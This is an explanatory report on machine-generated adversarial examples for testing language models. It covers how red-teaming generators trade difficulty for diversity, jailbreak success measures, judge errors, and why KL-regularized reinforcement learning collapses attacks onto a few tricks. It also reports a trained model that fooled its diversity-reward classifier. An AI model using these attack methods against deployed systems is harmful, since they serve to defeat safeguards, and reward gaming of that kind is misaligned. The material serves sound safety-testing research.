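# Diversity and difficulty in machine-generated adversarial examples

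## What adversarial example generators are asked to do

An adversarial example is an input that someone sought out because it makes an AI model fail. Developers use these examples to test a model before release and to train later versions against the failures they find. People can write them by hand, but that is slow and expensive, so researchers have built programs that write them automatically. Many of these programs are themselves language models. The more strongly one of these programs is optimized to cause failures, the more its output tends to narrow to variations on a few tricks that work.

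### Target, generator and judge

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, tested car navigation assistants that recommend places to drivers, one of them an industrial system from BMW. A typical request is "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4." The assistant should name an Italian restaurant rated 4 or higher, but a faulty one might overlook the rating, suggest a Chinese restaurant, or make up a restaurant that is not in its database.

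The assistant here is the *target model*, the one whose failures the tester is looking for. The *generator* is the model or search procedure that writes the requests. In this case, a search procedure picked features such as the cuisine, the minimum rating and the amount of slang, and a language model turned them into a request of at most twelve words. The *judge* decides whether the target failed. A judge can be a person, a program or a trained classifier. Sorokin and colleagues combined two kinds of judge. A language model graded the wording of the reply, and a numerical comparison checked the recommended place against the request. Each gave a score from 0 to 1, and the request counted as a failure if either score fell below 0.75.

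An example must also be *valid*, meaning that it is well formed and the failure it exposes is real. If no Italian restaurant with that rating exists, the assistant cannot satisfy the request, so a clumsy answer is not evidence of a weakness. Sorokin and colleagues excluded such cases from their counts.

### Altered inputs and newly written ones

The term "adversarial example" became familiar through research on image classifiers, models that sort pictures into fixed classes. In that research, the attacker changes an existing picture very slightly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, mention a typical limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel, which is too little to alter what the picture shows. Without such a limit, the attacker could replace a cat with a dog, and the answer "dog" would be correct. Text can also be changed in small ways, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness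 of Large Language Models* (2026) lists swapped characters and inserted or deleted words among them.

A generator that writes a request from scratch has no original to stay close to, and usually needs none. In the restaurant case, the assistant should respect the minimum rating however the driver phrases the request. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers almost always leave the space of inputs to language models unbounded, because any input might cause a failure. They add that an attacker's success is harder to define now that the output is free text instead of a class label. Success is easier to define in the restaurant case than in most, because a program can look up the rating.

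A test can combine the two kinds of input. Sorokin and colleagues altered some of their newly written requests, adding filler words such as "hm" to imitate natural speech and substituting sound-alike words to imitate speech recognition errors. This report mainly covers newly written inputs, where the conflict between difficulty and diversity is sharpest. A tester who perturbs a thousand different pictures gets a good deal of variety from the pictures themselves, but a generator that can write anything may produce the same input repeatedly.

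### Why testers want both difficulty and diversity

*Difficulty* is how likely an example is to make the target fail. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can cause a failure on one attempt but not the next. Careful testers therefore estimate difficulty over repeated attempts or several targets. The usual summary for a set of examples is the *attack success rate*, the share of generated examples on which the target fails. Some researchers instead report the share of test goals on which it fails. *Diversity* is how much the examples in a set differ from one another. It depends on the measure, because two requests can share almost no words and still expose the same fault.

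Testers want difficult examples because a determined adversary tries things, keeps what works and refines it. A 1% failure rate on ordinary requests would badly understate what such a person could achieve.

Diversity matters for a different reason. It indicates how many separate weaknesses the target has. Suppose a generator returns 500 requests that the navigation assistant fails, and in all of them the assistant missed the rating because a filler word came before it. The success rate looks impressive, but the tester has found only one bug. Once that bug is fixed, the tester still won't know how the assistant handles parking or prices.

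In practice, finding many failures conflicts with finding diverse ones. On an open-source navigation assistant, Sorokin and colleagues found about 136 failures per two-hour run with a search that rewarded failures alone, averaged over three underlying language models. A version that also rewarded distance from earlier failures found about 91. The researchers then grouped similar failures from all methods into clusters and drew equally large samples from each method. The failure-only search had reached 75% of the clusters and the diversified search 86%, a share called *coverage*. The trade-off was less favourable on the BMW system, where average failures fell from 196 to 147 and coverage, already high, rose only from 94% to 99%.

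A *diversity guardrail* is any reward, constraint, filter or procedure that makes generated examples differ from one another. The term does not refer to safety filters on the target. Some guardrails are very simple. For example, in *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026), a contest for tools that test a car-manual assistant, the organisers discarded any request nearly identical to an earlier one.

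### The 2022 experiment

Comparing generators on both diversity and difficulty goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits the 2022 paper with introducing the idea of training one language model to red-team another. The failure rates in the 2022 paper are for a chatbot from the start of that year and don't describe any current model.

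The target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters and a hand-written prompt at the start of each conversation that made it act as a chatbot. Gopher also generated the questions. Each test consisted of one question that could open a conversation and one reply. The researchers trained a much smaller Gopher model to classify replies as offensive or not, using the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, in which paid people try to provoke chatbots. The classifier was right 84.5% of the time on that dataset, so some of the replies it marked as offensive probably weren't.

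Perez and colleagues tried four ways of producing the questions. The simplest was *zero-shot* generation, in which the prompt contains no examples. They gave Gopher the beginning of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, let it continue, and repeated this until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them (3.7%).

For *few-shot* generation, the researchers placed five of these earlier questions in the list before Gopher continued it. They drew the five at random, giving each question a weight of e^(r/T), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and T was 0.1. A question with r = 1 therefore had about 22,000 times the weight of one with r = 0. The share of offensive replies rose to 7.7%. For *supervised learning*, the researchers trained Gopher to imitate the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies.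 They stopped after one pass through the data, partly to preserve variety, and the share reached 8.7%.

The fourth method was *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and reward. The generator writes a question, the chatbot answers, and the judge's score, r, determines the reward. Training then makes the wording of highly rewarded questions more probable and that of poorly rewarded ones less probable, and the cycle repeats. Perez and colleagues set the reward at −log(1 − r), which keeps rising as r approaches 1, or certainty, from about 0.7 at r = 0.5 to 4.6 at r = 0.99. A text without a question mark received a reward of −3.

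Nothing in this reward favours a new question over a repeat of an old one, and the researchers expected the generator to settle on a single winning question if they left it alone. They therefore added a *KL penalty*, a training term that charges the generator for moving away from its starting distribution. At each word, the penalty compares the probabilities that the generator now gives to the possible next words with those it gave at the start, when it was still the supervised generator. The quantity that training minimised was

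α × (KL penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss),

so a smaller α gave the generator more freedom to chase reward. The researchers tried α at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3.

They measured diversity mainly with *Self-BLEU*. BLEU is a machine translation score based on the word sequences two texts share, and Self-BLEU applies it to questions from the same set. A high score means that a question tends to closely match another in the set, so a lower score indicates more diversity. For comparison, they included the 2,598 opening questions that people had written for the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset.

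| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Human-written | 11.7% | 48.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 |

Perez and colleagues plotted these results with difficulty on the horizontal axis and Self-BLEU on the vertical axis, inverted so that higher points mean more diversity. An ideal generator would be at the top right. The actual generators run from the top left to the bottom right, with diversity falling as difficulty rises. Self-BLEU measures only shared wording, but three other measures of diversity rank the six generators in the same order.

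With α at 0.3, the generator drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". A typical one was "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The question is harmless, but the chatbot tended to answer such questions with plans to spy on people, which the judge marked as offensive. The generator had found one real weakness and kept exploiting it. Researchers call this concentration on one or a few patterns *mode collapse*.

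Diversity fell unevenly. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.35 doubled the success rate and raised Self-BLEU by more than 27 points. Lowering it again to 0.3 increased the success rate by about the same amount but raised Self-BLEU by only 5 points. Three settings are too few to establish the shape of the curve, but they show that a small change in the penalty can turn a generator about as varied as the human writers into one that mostly repeats itself.

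To learn why the chatbot failed, Perez and colleagues sorted the 18,444 failures from the zero-shot generator, which had the lowest success rate of the four, into 100 clusters. The clusters revealed several distinct faults. For example, the chatbot went along with questions that had a dubious premise, and it answered questions about embarrassing moments with vulgarity. Different faults called for different repairs, including two that a test set about invisibility would not have led to. The researchers suggested countering dubious premises by adding sample conversations in which a speaker objects to the premise. A joke about dyslexia that the chatbot repeatedly told occurred 546 times in its training text, where developers could delete it before training a successor.

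### No single winner

One method *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* consists of the methods that no other method dominates. Perez and colleagues reported that the zero-shot, few-shot and reinforcement-learning generators formed the front with the human-written questions. The supervised generator was not on it, because the human-written questions were both harder and more varied. In a summary for general readers, they therefore recommended using the methods as a collection, some to cover many kinds of failure and others to model adversaries.

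A front depends on which methods are compared. In the appendix to the 2022 paper, the researchers repeated the zero-shot and few-shot methods with a smaller generator of 7 billion parameters against the same chatbot. Its most aggressive few-shot setting drew offensive replies to 13.4% of questions at a Self-BLEU of 33.7. That beats the human-written set and the large model's zero-shot and few-shot generators on both difficulty and diversity, so they all drop off the front when the small generator is included. Neither axis measures whether the questions themselves are offensive. The judge rated 36% of the small generator's questions as offensive, compared with 7% for the large few-shot generator and nearly 36% for the human writers.

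Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, repeated the experiment with much smaller models, using GPT-2 Large as the generator and BlenderBot, a public chatbot, as the target. Their strongest reinforcement-learning generator drew offensive replies to 69% of its questions, and 83% of its lines contained the same sexual word. It had started from few-shot questions in which that word was already common. Another generator started from zero-shot questions and stayed almost as varied as that set, but succeeded only 4% of the time, so reinforcement learning did not narrow the output in every case. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found narrowing again with newer open models. Over three reinforcement-learning runs, the attacks for a given test goal lost on average 37% to 39% of their spread while their success rate rose.

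## Measuring difficulty and diversity

Whether a generator seems to sacrifice diversity for difficulty depends partly on how the tester measures them. If the definition of success is loose enough, every generator scores 100% on difficulty and the most varied one looks best. A generator can also score well on diversity by phrasing one trick in many ways if the measure compares only wording. Any comparison of generators therefore starts with choosing the measures.

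### Four measures of difficulty

*First-attempt success* is the share of test goals on which the generator's first example makes the target fail. *Success within k attempts* is the share of goals on which at least one of k attempts makes the target fail. The attempts can be different examples or repeated tries of the same one. The *repeated failure rate* is the share of replies that fail when the tester sends a single example many times. The *panel count* is the number of models in a fixed group that fail on an example.

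Extra attempts raise the success rate even when the examples get no better. If every attempt on a goal succeeds independently with probability p, then

P(success within k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate that an attack with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 60% chance of working within 90 attempts. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse.) For eight attempts, the formula gives these values:

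| Success per attempt | Success within eight attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 40% | 98% |
| 80% | over 99.9% |

A test that allows eight attempts would hardly distinguish a generator that succeeds on 80% of attempts from one that succeeds on 40%, because both would almost always succeed at least once. In Tava, the trained generators from all three runs succeeded within eight attempts on all 26 goals, but their first-attempt success rates were 58%, 73% and 81%, a gap of six goals between the lowest and the highest.

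The formula needs a separate success probability p for each goal. Suppose one generator always succeeds on half the goals and never on the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every goal. Both average 50% success on the first attempt. Within eight attempts, the first generator is still at 50%, while the second reaches 99.6%. Reporting success rates for both one attempt and eight shows whether some goals are out of reach or the generator just needs more tries.

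Success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Nguyen and colleagues show how much such a mismatch can matter. They tested two methods on Vicuna, a model from 2023. When the first method could draw up to 25 replies per goal and the second drew only one, the first method's success rate was 32 percentage points higher. When both could draw five, it was 50 points lower. The researchers had also cut the first method's number of separate searches, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal.

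### Errors by the judge

All four measures depend on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues scored the same attacks with several judges. One, a keyword judge, counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Another, a language model, checked whether the reply answered the request specifically and convincingly. For an attack that involved translation, the success rate was 96.0% according to the keyword judge and 2.7% according to the language model. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English.

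More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge mistakes 1% of acceptable replies for failures, and the errors are independent, it will report at least one failure in 100 acceptable replies 63% of the time. Such errors make another of Nguyen and colleagues' results harder to interpret. They sent 50 harmful requests, with no attack applied, to Llama 2, also a 2023 model. In the main benchmark, neither judge counted any successes. When the researchers drew 100 replies to each request, the keyword judge counted at least one success for all 50 requests, and the language model judge did so for half. Some of those successes probably reflect a small real chance that Llama 2 fails on each try. But the replies included incoherent and irrelevant text, so a tester would need people to check a sample before trusting the 50%.

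### Lucky failures and relative difficulty

An example can look difficult by chance. Suppose a model gets each of 1,000 questions wrong half the time. If the tester asks each question five times, the model will get about 31 of them wrong every time. A list of the hardest questions will consist of those 31, though they are no harder than the rest. The tester can correct for this by testing the selected examples again on fresh attempts.

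In *QuickScope*, Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown (2026) searched for hard question templates, each of which can produce many versions of a question with different names and numbers. Their adaptive search concentrated its attempts on templates that looked hard and ranked them by the lower end of a confidence interval for the failure rate. They then retested the top templates until each had at least 200 samples. Some templates that had looked hard under uniform sampling turned out to be only moderately hard. But on two of the three benchmarks, the difference at the top of the list was small. The average failure rate was above 99% for the ten hardest templates from the adaptive search and below 98% for the ten hardest from uniform sampling.

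Testers must also decide whether difficulty should be absolute or relative to the complexity of the task. Lundy and colleagues compared the two on DyVal, a benchmark that builds problems from a tree-like graph of smaller steps. Their absolute measure was the error rate, and their relative one was

complexity-weighted error = error rate / log₂(c^d),

where c is the number of branches at each step and d is the depth of the graph. With two branches, the denominator is simply the depth. A problem of depth 2 that the model gets wrong 90% of the time scores 0.45, while one of depth 8 that it always gets wrong scores only 0.125.

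The two measures led to almost entirely different test sets, with only six templates in common among the top 100 of each. The search for absolute difficulty mostly found deep problems, while the search for relative difficulty mostly found problems of depth 2 or 3. The templates from the second search were nearly as difficult, with an average error rate of 91% for the top ten, compared with 99% for the first. Failures on simple problems are usually more interesting to someone looking for bugs.

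### Difficulty without validity

Rewarding a generator only for failures encourages it to write problems with no correct answer, because that is the easiest way to make every model fail. The method in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi et al., October 2026) is designed to address this risk.

They worked with pairs of computing problems that look alike but belong to different complexity classes. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input size. Nobody knows such an algorithm for NP-complete problems. For example, deciding whether a network can be coloured with two colours so that no linked points match is in P, but the same question with three colours is NP-complete.

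A language model rewrote textbook versions of these problems to make them harder to recognise, and four other models tried to solve each rewrite by writing a program. A rewrite's score was the number of these four models that had solved the original but failed on the rewrite. After each round, the first model was given the shortcut that the successful models had used and tried to block it, for up to ten rounds.

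Every rewrite first had to pass a *validity gate*. A correct reference program had to reproduce the answers to all the examples in the new text. A model outside the panel had to solve the rewritten problem and pass a basic set of tests. Automatic scans checked that the text kept the numerical limits and did not name the algorithm. A language model from a different company than the generator's also graded the text for clarity, completeness, faithfulness and naturalness, but a high grade could not make up for a failed check.

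The gate let some bad rewrites through. Three programmers compared 480 of them with the originals and found 20 (4.2%) that changed the task or introduced an error, which the researchers removed. If the unchecked rewrites have the same error rate, roughly 70 of the 2,114 in the benchmark are faulty. The gate also limits difficulty, because it rejects any valid problem that the outside model cannot solve.

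The rewrites were harder for other models too. Across twelve models, none of them on the panel but some closely related to its members, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on the P problems and from 61.4% to 41.9% on the NP-complete ones. The larger drop on the easier class suggests that models had been relying on familiar textbook wording. However, about a fifth of the failed test cases on NP-complete problems came from malformed or truncated code rather than the wrong method, so those cases are weak evidence about whether the model understood the problem.

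### Measures of diversity

Diversity measures fall into two groups. Some compare texts with one another, and others sort the texts into categories and count. Three requests to a car assistant are enough to show how the first group works:

1. "find an Italian restaurant rated four"
2. "find an Italian restaurant rated five"
3. "is there parking near the station"

*Self-BLEU*, the measure of shared wording in the 2022 experiment, is an average over the set:

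Self-BLEU = (1/N) × Σ BLEU(text i, all other texts).

In its simplest form, BLEU is the share of words in a text that also occur in another text. Five of the six words in request 1 occur in request 2, and vice versa. Request 3 shares no words with either. Self-BLEU is therefore (5/6 + 5/6 + 0)/3 = 0.56. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses this single-word version and reports 1 − Self-BLEU as a diversity score, which is 0.44 here. Standard BLEU also counts longer word sequences, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

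*Mean pairwise embedding distance* aims to compare meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the measure is the average over all pairs:

D = mean of [1 − cos(vector i, vector j)].

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose the three requests had the vectors (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1). The distances would be 0.04 between requests 1 and 2, 1 between 1 and 3, and 0.72 between 2 and 3, for a mean of 0.59.

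Tava built a measure of narrowing on this distance. *Attack diversity retention* compares a generator before and after training on the same goals:

retention = (trained generator's mean within-goal distance) / (untrained generator's mean within-goal distance).

Suppose training reduces the distance from 0.30 to 0.15 on one goal and leaves it at 0.10 on another. Retention is then 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63. This is lower than the plain average of the two ratios, 0.75, because goals with more initial variety carry more weight. Measuring distance within each goal prevents a varied list of goals from making the generator look varied. But a generator that used the same eight templates for every goal could still have a retention of 1.

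The second group of measures needs categories. For a *topic-cluster count*, an algorithm groups similar examples and the tester counts the groups. *Coverage* uses categories fixed in advance and gives the share of them in which the generator found at least a set number of failures. *Normalised entropy* shows how evenly the failures are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln K,

where pᵢ is the share of failures in category i and K is the number of categories. It runs from 0, when all failures are in one category, to 1, when every category has the same number. Suppose two generators each find ten failures, and the tester sorts them into faults involving ratings, cuisine, parking and prices:

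| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the four categories | 8, 1, 1, 0 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| Number of groups found | 3 | 4 |
| Coverage (at least two failures) | 25% | 100% |
| Normalised entropy | 0.46 | 0.99 |

A looks almost as good as B by the number of groups, but the other two rows show that nearly all of A's failures have the same cause. Tava's results show a similar difference between measures. The three runs ended with nearly the same retention, but one broad strategy accounted for 79% of successful attacks in one run, while in another no strategy accounted for more than 32%.

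### How the measures mislead

Padding improves Self-BLEU. If a generator adds six random words to each of the three requests above, without repeating any, only five of the twelve words in each of requests 1 and 2 have a match. Self-BLEU falls from 0.56 to 0.28, although the requests still ask for the same things.

Length can distort embedding distance in the opposite direction. In Tava's experiment, longer attacks were closer together even before training, with average distances of about 0.20 for the longest third of pairs and 0.25 for the shortest. Attacks then grew during training, to about twice their original length in two of the runs, so length may explain some of the measured loss of diversity. Comparing only pairs of similar length raised the final retention figures by 0.07 to 0.09, which still left a clear loss. The correction was incomplete because the longest band had no upper limit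 and nearly all the later pairs in those two runs fell into it.

Self-BLEU also rises with the number of texts, since each one is compared with more others. Without request 2, the Self-BLEU of the other two requests is 0. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) found this problem in their own data for *AgentPhishing*, a test of how email assistants respond to fraudulent messages. One set of emails had a Self-BLEU of 0.232 and seemed to be the second most varied of seven. When they compared sets of about 35 emails each, its score was 0.311 and it was the least varied. Cluster counts and coverage also tend to grow with sample size, so Sorokin and colleagues drew equally large samples from each method before computing coverage.

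Finally, a diversity score can include examples that don't work. A generator that writes random sentences would score very well on Self-BLEU but find almost no successful attacks. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), which introduces a way to train attack generators, reports a less extreme case. One rival method had more varied wording than the new generator, but only 7.36% of its attacks succeeded. Another rival, Rainbow Teaming, also scored as more diverse on Self-BLEU, with 0.29 against the new generator's 0.64 (lower is more diverse). Yet clustering found only 33 unique attacks from Rainbow Teaming, compared with 134 from the new generator.

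### Different wording, same approach

Mistaking new wording for a new strategy is the hardest error to correct. The best evidence on this comes from mathematics, where people can say fairly clearly whether two solutions use the same method. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish *surface-level diversity* (wording, notation and layout) from *approach-level diversity* (how a problem is solved). Two solutions count as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or view it differently, for example through coordinates instead of classical geometry.

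The researchers collected human judgments on 80 pairs of correct solutions and compared them with two standard measures, embedding distance and word-pair overlap. Both measures sometimes placed two versions of one approach further apart than two different approaches. One reason is that correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as the restated conditions and the answer format, which makes different approaches look similar. When the researchers reworded solutions without changing the approach, even small local changes pushed the two versions further apart than solutions with different approaches.

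To test more measures, Lee and colleagues had a language model group solutions by approach. It agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs, while human annotators agreed with each other on 80%. Standard measures could usually distinguish a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but they did much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. Such measures may therefore detect a complete collapse in diversity but miss a gradual decline.

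The gap between measured and actual diversity widened when the measure became a training target. Lee and colleagues counted the distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions to each problem. A small model averaged 2.30 approaches before training, 1.79 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 1.52 when a reward for varied wording was added. The model's wording stayed varied, but 81% of the gain in textual diversity late in training came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach. A reward for using different equations did slightly better than ordinary training in this model and worse in a larger one.

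Directly rewarding different approaches did not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues used one language model to group solutions by approach and reward rare approaches during training, and a second, independent model to check the result. The number of approaches fell by 18% when counted by the model that gave the reward, and by 38% when counted by the independent one. The trained model had apparently learned to write solutions that only the first model classified as different.

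These experiments used fairly small models and no adversarial examples. Requests to a car assistant are short and share less standard text than mathematical solutions, so shared text is probably a weaker source of error there, but the requests are just as easy to paraphrase. A tester who wants to count separate weaknesses should group failures by cause, check some of the groups by hand, and use a different judge from the one that trained the generator.

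### Counting only new successes

One safeguard is to count an example only if it both succeeds and is new, because separate rates for success and novelty don't show whether the same examples achieved both. Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, made this combined count the main measure in a study of a classifier for toxic online comments. They used five categories of toxicity, such as threats and insults. For each test, they held one category back, gave the generator 25 comments from the others, and counted how many of its new comments both fooled the classifier and belonged to the missing category.

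No tested method exceeded 6% on any category. When identity attacks were the missing category, the method with the highest success rate fooled the classifier with 57% of its comments, but none of those comments were identity attacks. These results are from 2024 and used older models. The language model that assigned the categories was right only 76% to 86% of the time on a balanced sample, so rates this low are uncertain.

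More recent work applies the same principle. Lee and colleagues count approaches only among correct solutions, and Sorokin and colleagues compute coverage only from failures. Lundy and colleagues count a template only once they are confident that its failure rate exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 80%, their ordinary search on DyVal confirmed 81 hard templates, all of them arithmetic problems. When they added a penalty for similarity to templates already confirmed, the search confirmed only 46, but six of those involved linear equations, a kind of failure that the first search missed.

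### Setting the threshold in advance

Another safeguard is to decide what counts as mode collapse before looking at the results, so that a researcher can't choose whichever measure or cutoff makes a generator look varied. Tan and colleagues set their criterion in advance for the emails in AgentPhishing. Their program repeatedly revised an email generator's instructions, separately for each of six target models, and they wanted to know whether the revisions had made the emails repetitive.

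They compared each set with emails from the original instructions. A set counted as collapsed if its Self-BLEU was at least 1.3 times the original value, or if its *distinct-2* score was at most 0.7 times the original value. Distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of word pairs. In the three requests above, 11 of the 15 pairs are different, so the score is 0.73.

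None of the sets met either condition, and two were more varied than the original. The emails written against the target whose behaviour had worsened most came close, with a Self-BLEU of 0.311 against a limit of 0.317. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter limit or one more round of revision might have changed the result. With about 35 emails per set, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Both conditions also compare only wording, so a set of emails that all used the same method of persuasion could pass.

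Tava's criterion counts a generator as narrowed only if its attacks have become more successful and, to allow for chance, the entire 95% confidence interval for its retention is below 0.75. In one interim check, the interval reached 0.754, so that run did not yet qualify. Tava fixed the criterion before training but decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results. This weakens the safeguard, because someone who can choose when to stop can wait until the results happen to meet the criterion.

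## Why searching for failures produces near-copies

Tava's generators repeated themselves more and more, although nobody rewarded them for it. Part of the reason is the objective that such training maximises. The optimal generator for this objective has a simple formula, and it often puts most of its output into whatever succeeds most often.

### The best possible generator

Let π(y) be the probability that the generator writes example y, and π₀(y) the probability that a reference generator writes it. The reference is normally the same model before training. If s(y) is the example's success rate, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises

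expected success − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) s(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The number β is the price of moving away from the reference. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation of the best π. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the first step is to add the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

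s(y) − β(ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0,

and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one example, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × e^((s(a) − s(b))/β).

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues draw two conclusions from this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026). First, a small difference in success rate becomes an exponentially larger difference in probability. At β = 0.1, an advantage of 45 percentage points cancels a 90-to-1 disadvantage in the reference, and at β = 0.05, half that advantage is enough. Second, two examples with the same success rate keep the ratio they had in the reference, so lowering β does not help an example that works as well as the others but that the reference rarely produces.

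The objective does not reward the generator for covering separate failure modes. The KL term discourages repeating a single text, because that would be far from a varied reference. But it treats texts as separate items even when they expose the same fault, so fifty ways of asking for a restaurant rated four can satisfy it as well as fifty requests that expose different bugs.

### Diversity can rise before it falls

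Suppose a generator for the navigation assistant writes three kinds of request. Plain requests make up 90% of its output before training and fail 5% of the time. Requests with slang make up 9% and fail 30% of the time. Requests with a filler word just before the rating make up only 1%, but they fail 60% of the time. The formula gives the best shares for any β:

| | Plain | Slang | Filler word | Mean success | Effective number of kinds |
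|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.4 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 2.4 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 2.7 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 1.1 |

For β = 0.1, the three reference shares are multiplied by e^0.5, e^3 and e^6 (about 1.6, 20 and 403). This gives 1.48, 1.81 and 4.03, and dividing each by their sum, 7.33, gives the shares in the table. The last column is the exponential of the entropy, e^(−Σ p ln p), which equals 3 when the three kinds are equally common and 1 when only one is left.

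Moderate pressure increases both success and diversity here, because almost all of the reference's examples were plain requests and training makes the rarer kinds more common. The effective number of kinds peaks at almost 3 near β = 0.12. Below that, further gains in success reduce diversity, and the loss grows quickly. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 adds 18 percentage points of success and removes nearly all the variety.

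The 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues was similarly sensitive to its weight α, which corresponds to β = α/(1 − α). With their reward of −log(1 − r), where r is the judge's score, the formula multiplies a question's reference probability by (1 − r)^(−1/β). This multiplier is about 350 times larger for a question scored at 0.99 than for one scored at 0.5 when α = 0.4, and about 9,200 times larger when α = 0.3. Their generators may not have reached the optimum that the formula describes, but these figures suggest why such a small change in α mattered so much.

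### When the best generator stays varied

The three-kind example assumes that every request of one kind has the same chance of failing. Suppose instead that the assistant always gives the same reply to the same request. A 60% failure rate then means 60% of the filler-word requests always fail and the rest never do. Every successful example has a success rate of exactly 1, so the formula doesn't change the ratios among them.

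*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the best generator in this case approaches the *filtered model*, the reference generator with its unsuccessful examples removed. In the restaurant example, the filtered model would write 58% plain requests, 35% slang and 8% filler words. Every request would succeed, and the effective number of kinds would be 2.4, compared with 1.4 for the reference generator.

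A tester can sample from the filtered model without any training by generating examples and keeping those that work. Perez and colleagues in effect did this when they collected 18,444 failures from their zero-shot generator, but they had to generate about 27 questions for each failure.

Training is meant to make the filtering unnecessary, but the trained model may not match the filtered one. Dymetman argues that a language model can easily learn to write one successful text almost every time, but that learning to produce all successful texts in the right proportions is much harder and sometimes impossible. If β is small, a generator that cannot match those proportions gains more by repeating one successful text.

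Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence succeeds if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 sequences. The generator chose each symbol based only on the previous one, so it had no record of the first when it chose the third. At β = 0.2, 97% of its output consisted of three sequences, 000, 111 and 222, because copying the previous symbol always makes the first and last match. At β = 0.1, 97% of its output was 000. When he instead fitted the same kind of generator directly to the proportions of the filtered model, it kept more variety but succeeded only about 39% of the time. Real language models are far more flexible than this generator, and Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, so the argument doesn't show how much of the narrowing in practice comes from this limitation.

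### How group-relative updates work

Tava trained the generators with *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which scores each example against others that the generator wrote for the same goal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces GRPO to DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning.

In Tava's experiments, each update began with the generator writing 16 attacks for each of 96 goals. The target answered every attack, and the judge gave a reward r of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Within each group of 16, every attack then received an *advantage*:

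advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If one of the 16 attacks in a group succeeds, its advantage is nearly 4, and each failed attack gets about −0.25. With eight successes, each success gets +1 and each failure −1. With 15 successes, each success gets only about 0.25 and the one failure gets nearly −4. If all 16 attacks succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training. The method therefore strongly promotes rare successes at the start of training and strongly suppresses rare failures at the end.

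The next step updates the generator, a language model that writes in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Training makes each token of an attack more probable in its context if the attack's advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. *Clipping* removes the incentive to move a token's probability further in the same direction once it has risen or fallen by 20% since the start of the update. A KL penalty pulls the generator towards the version from before this training.

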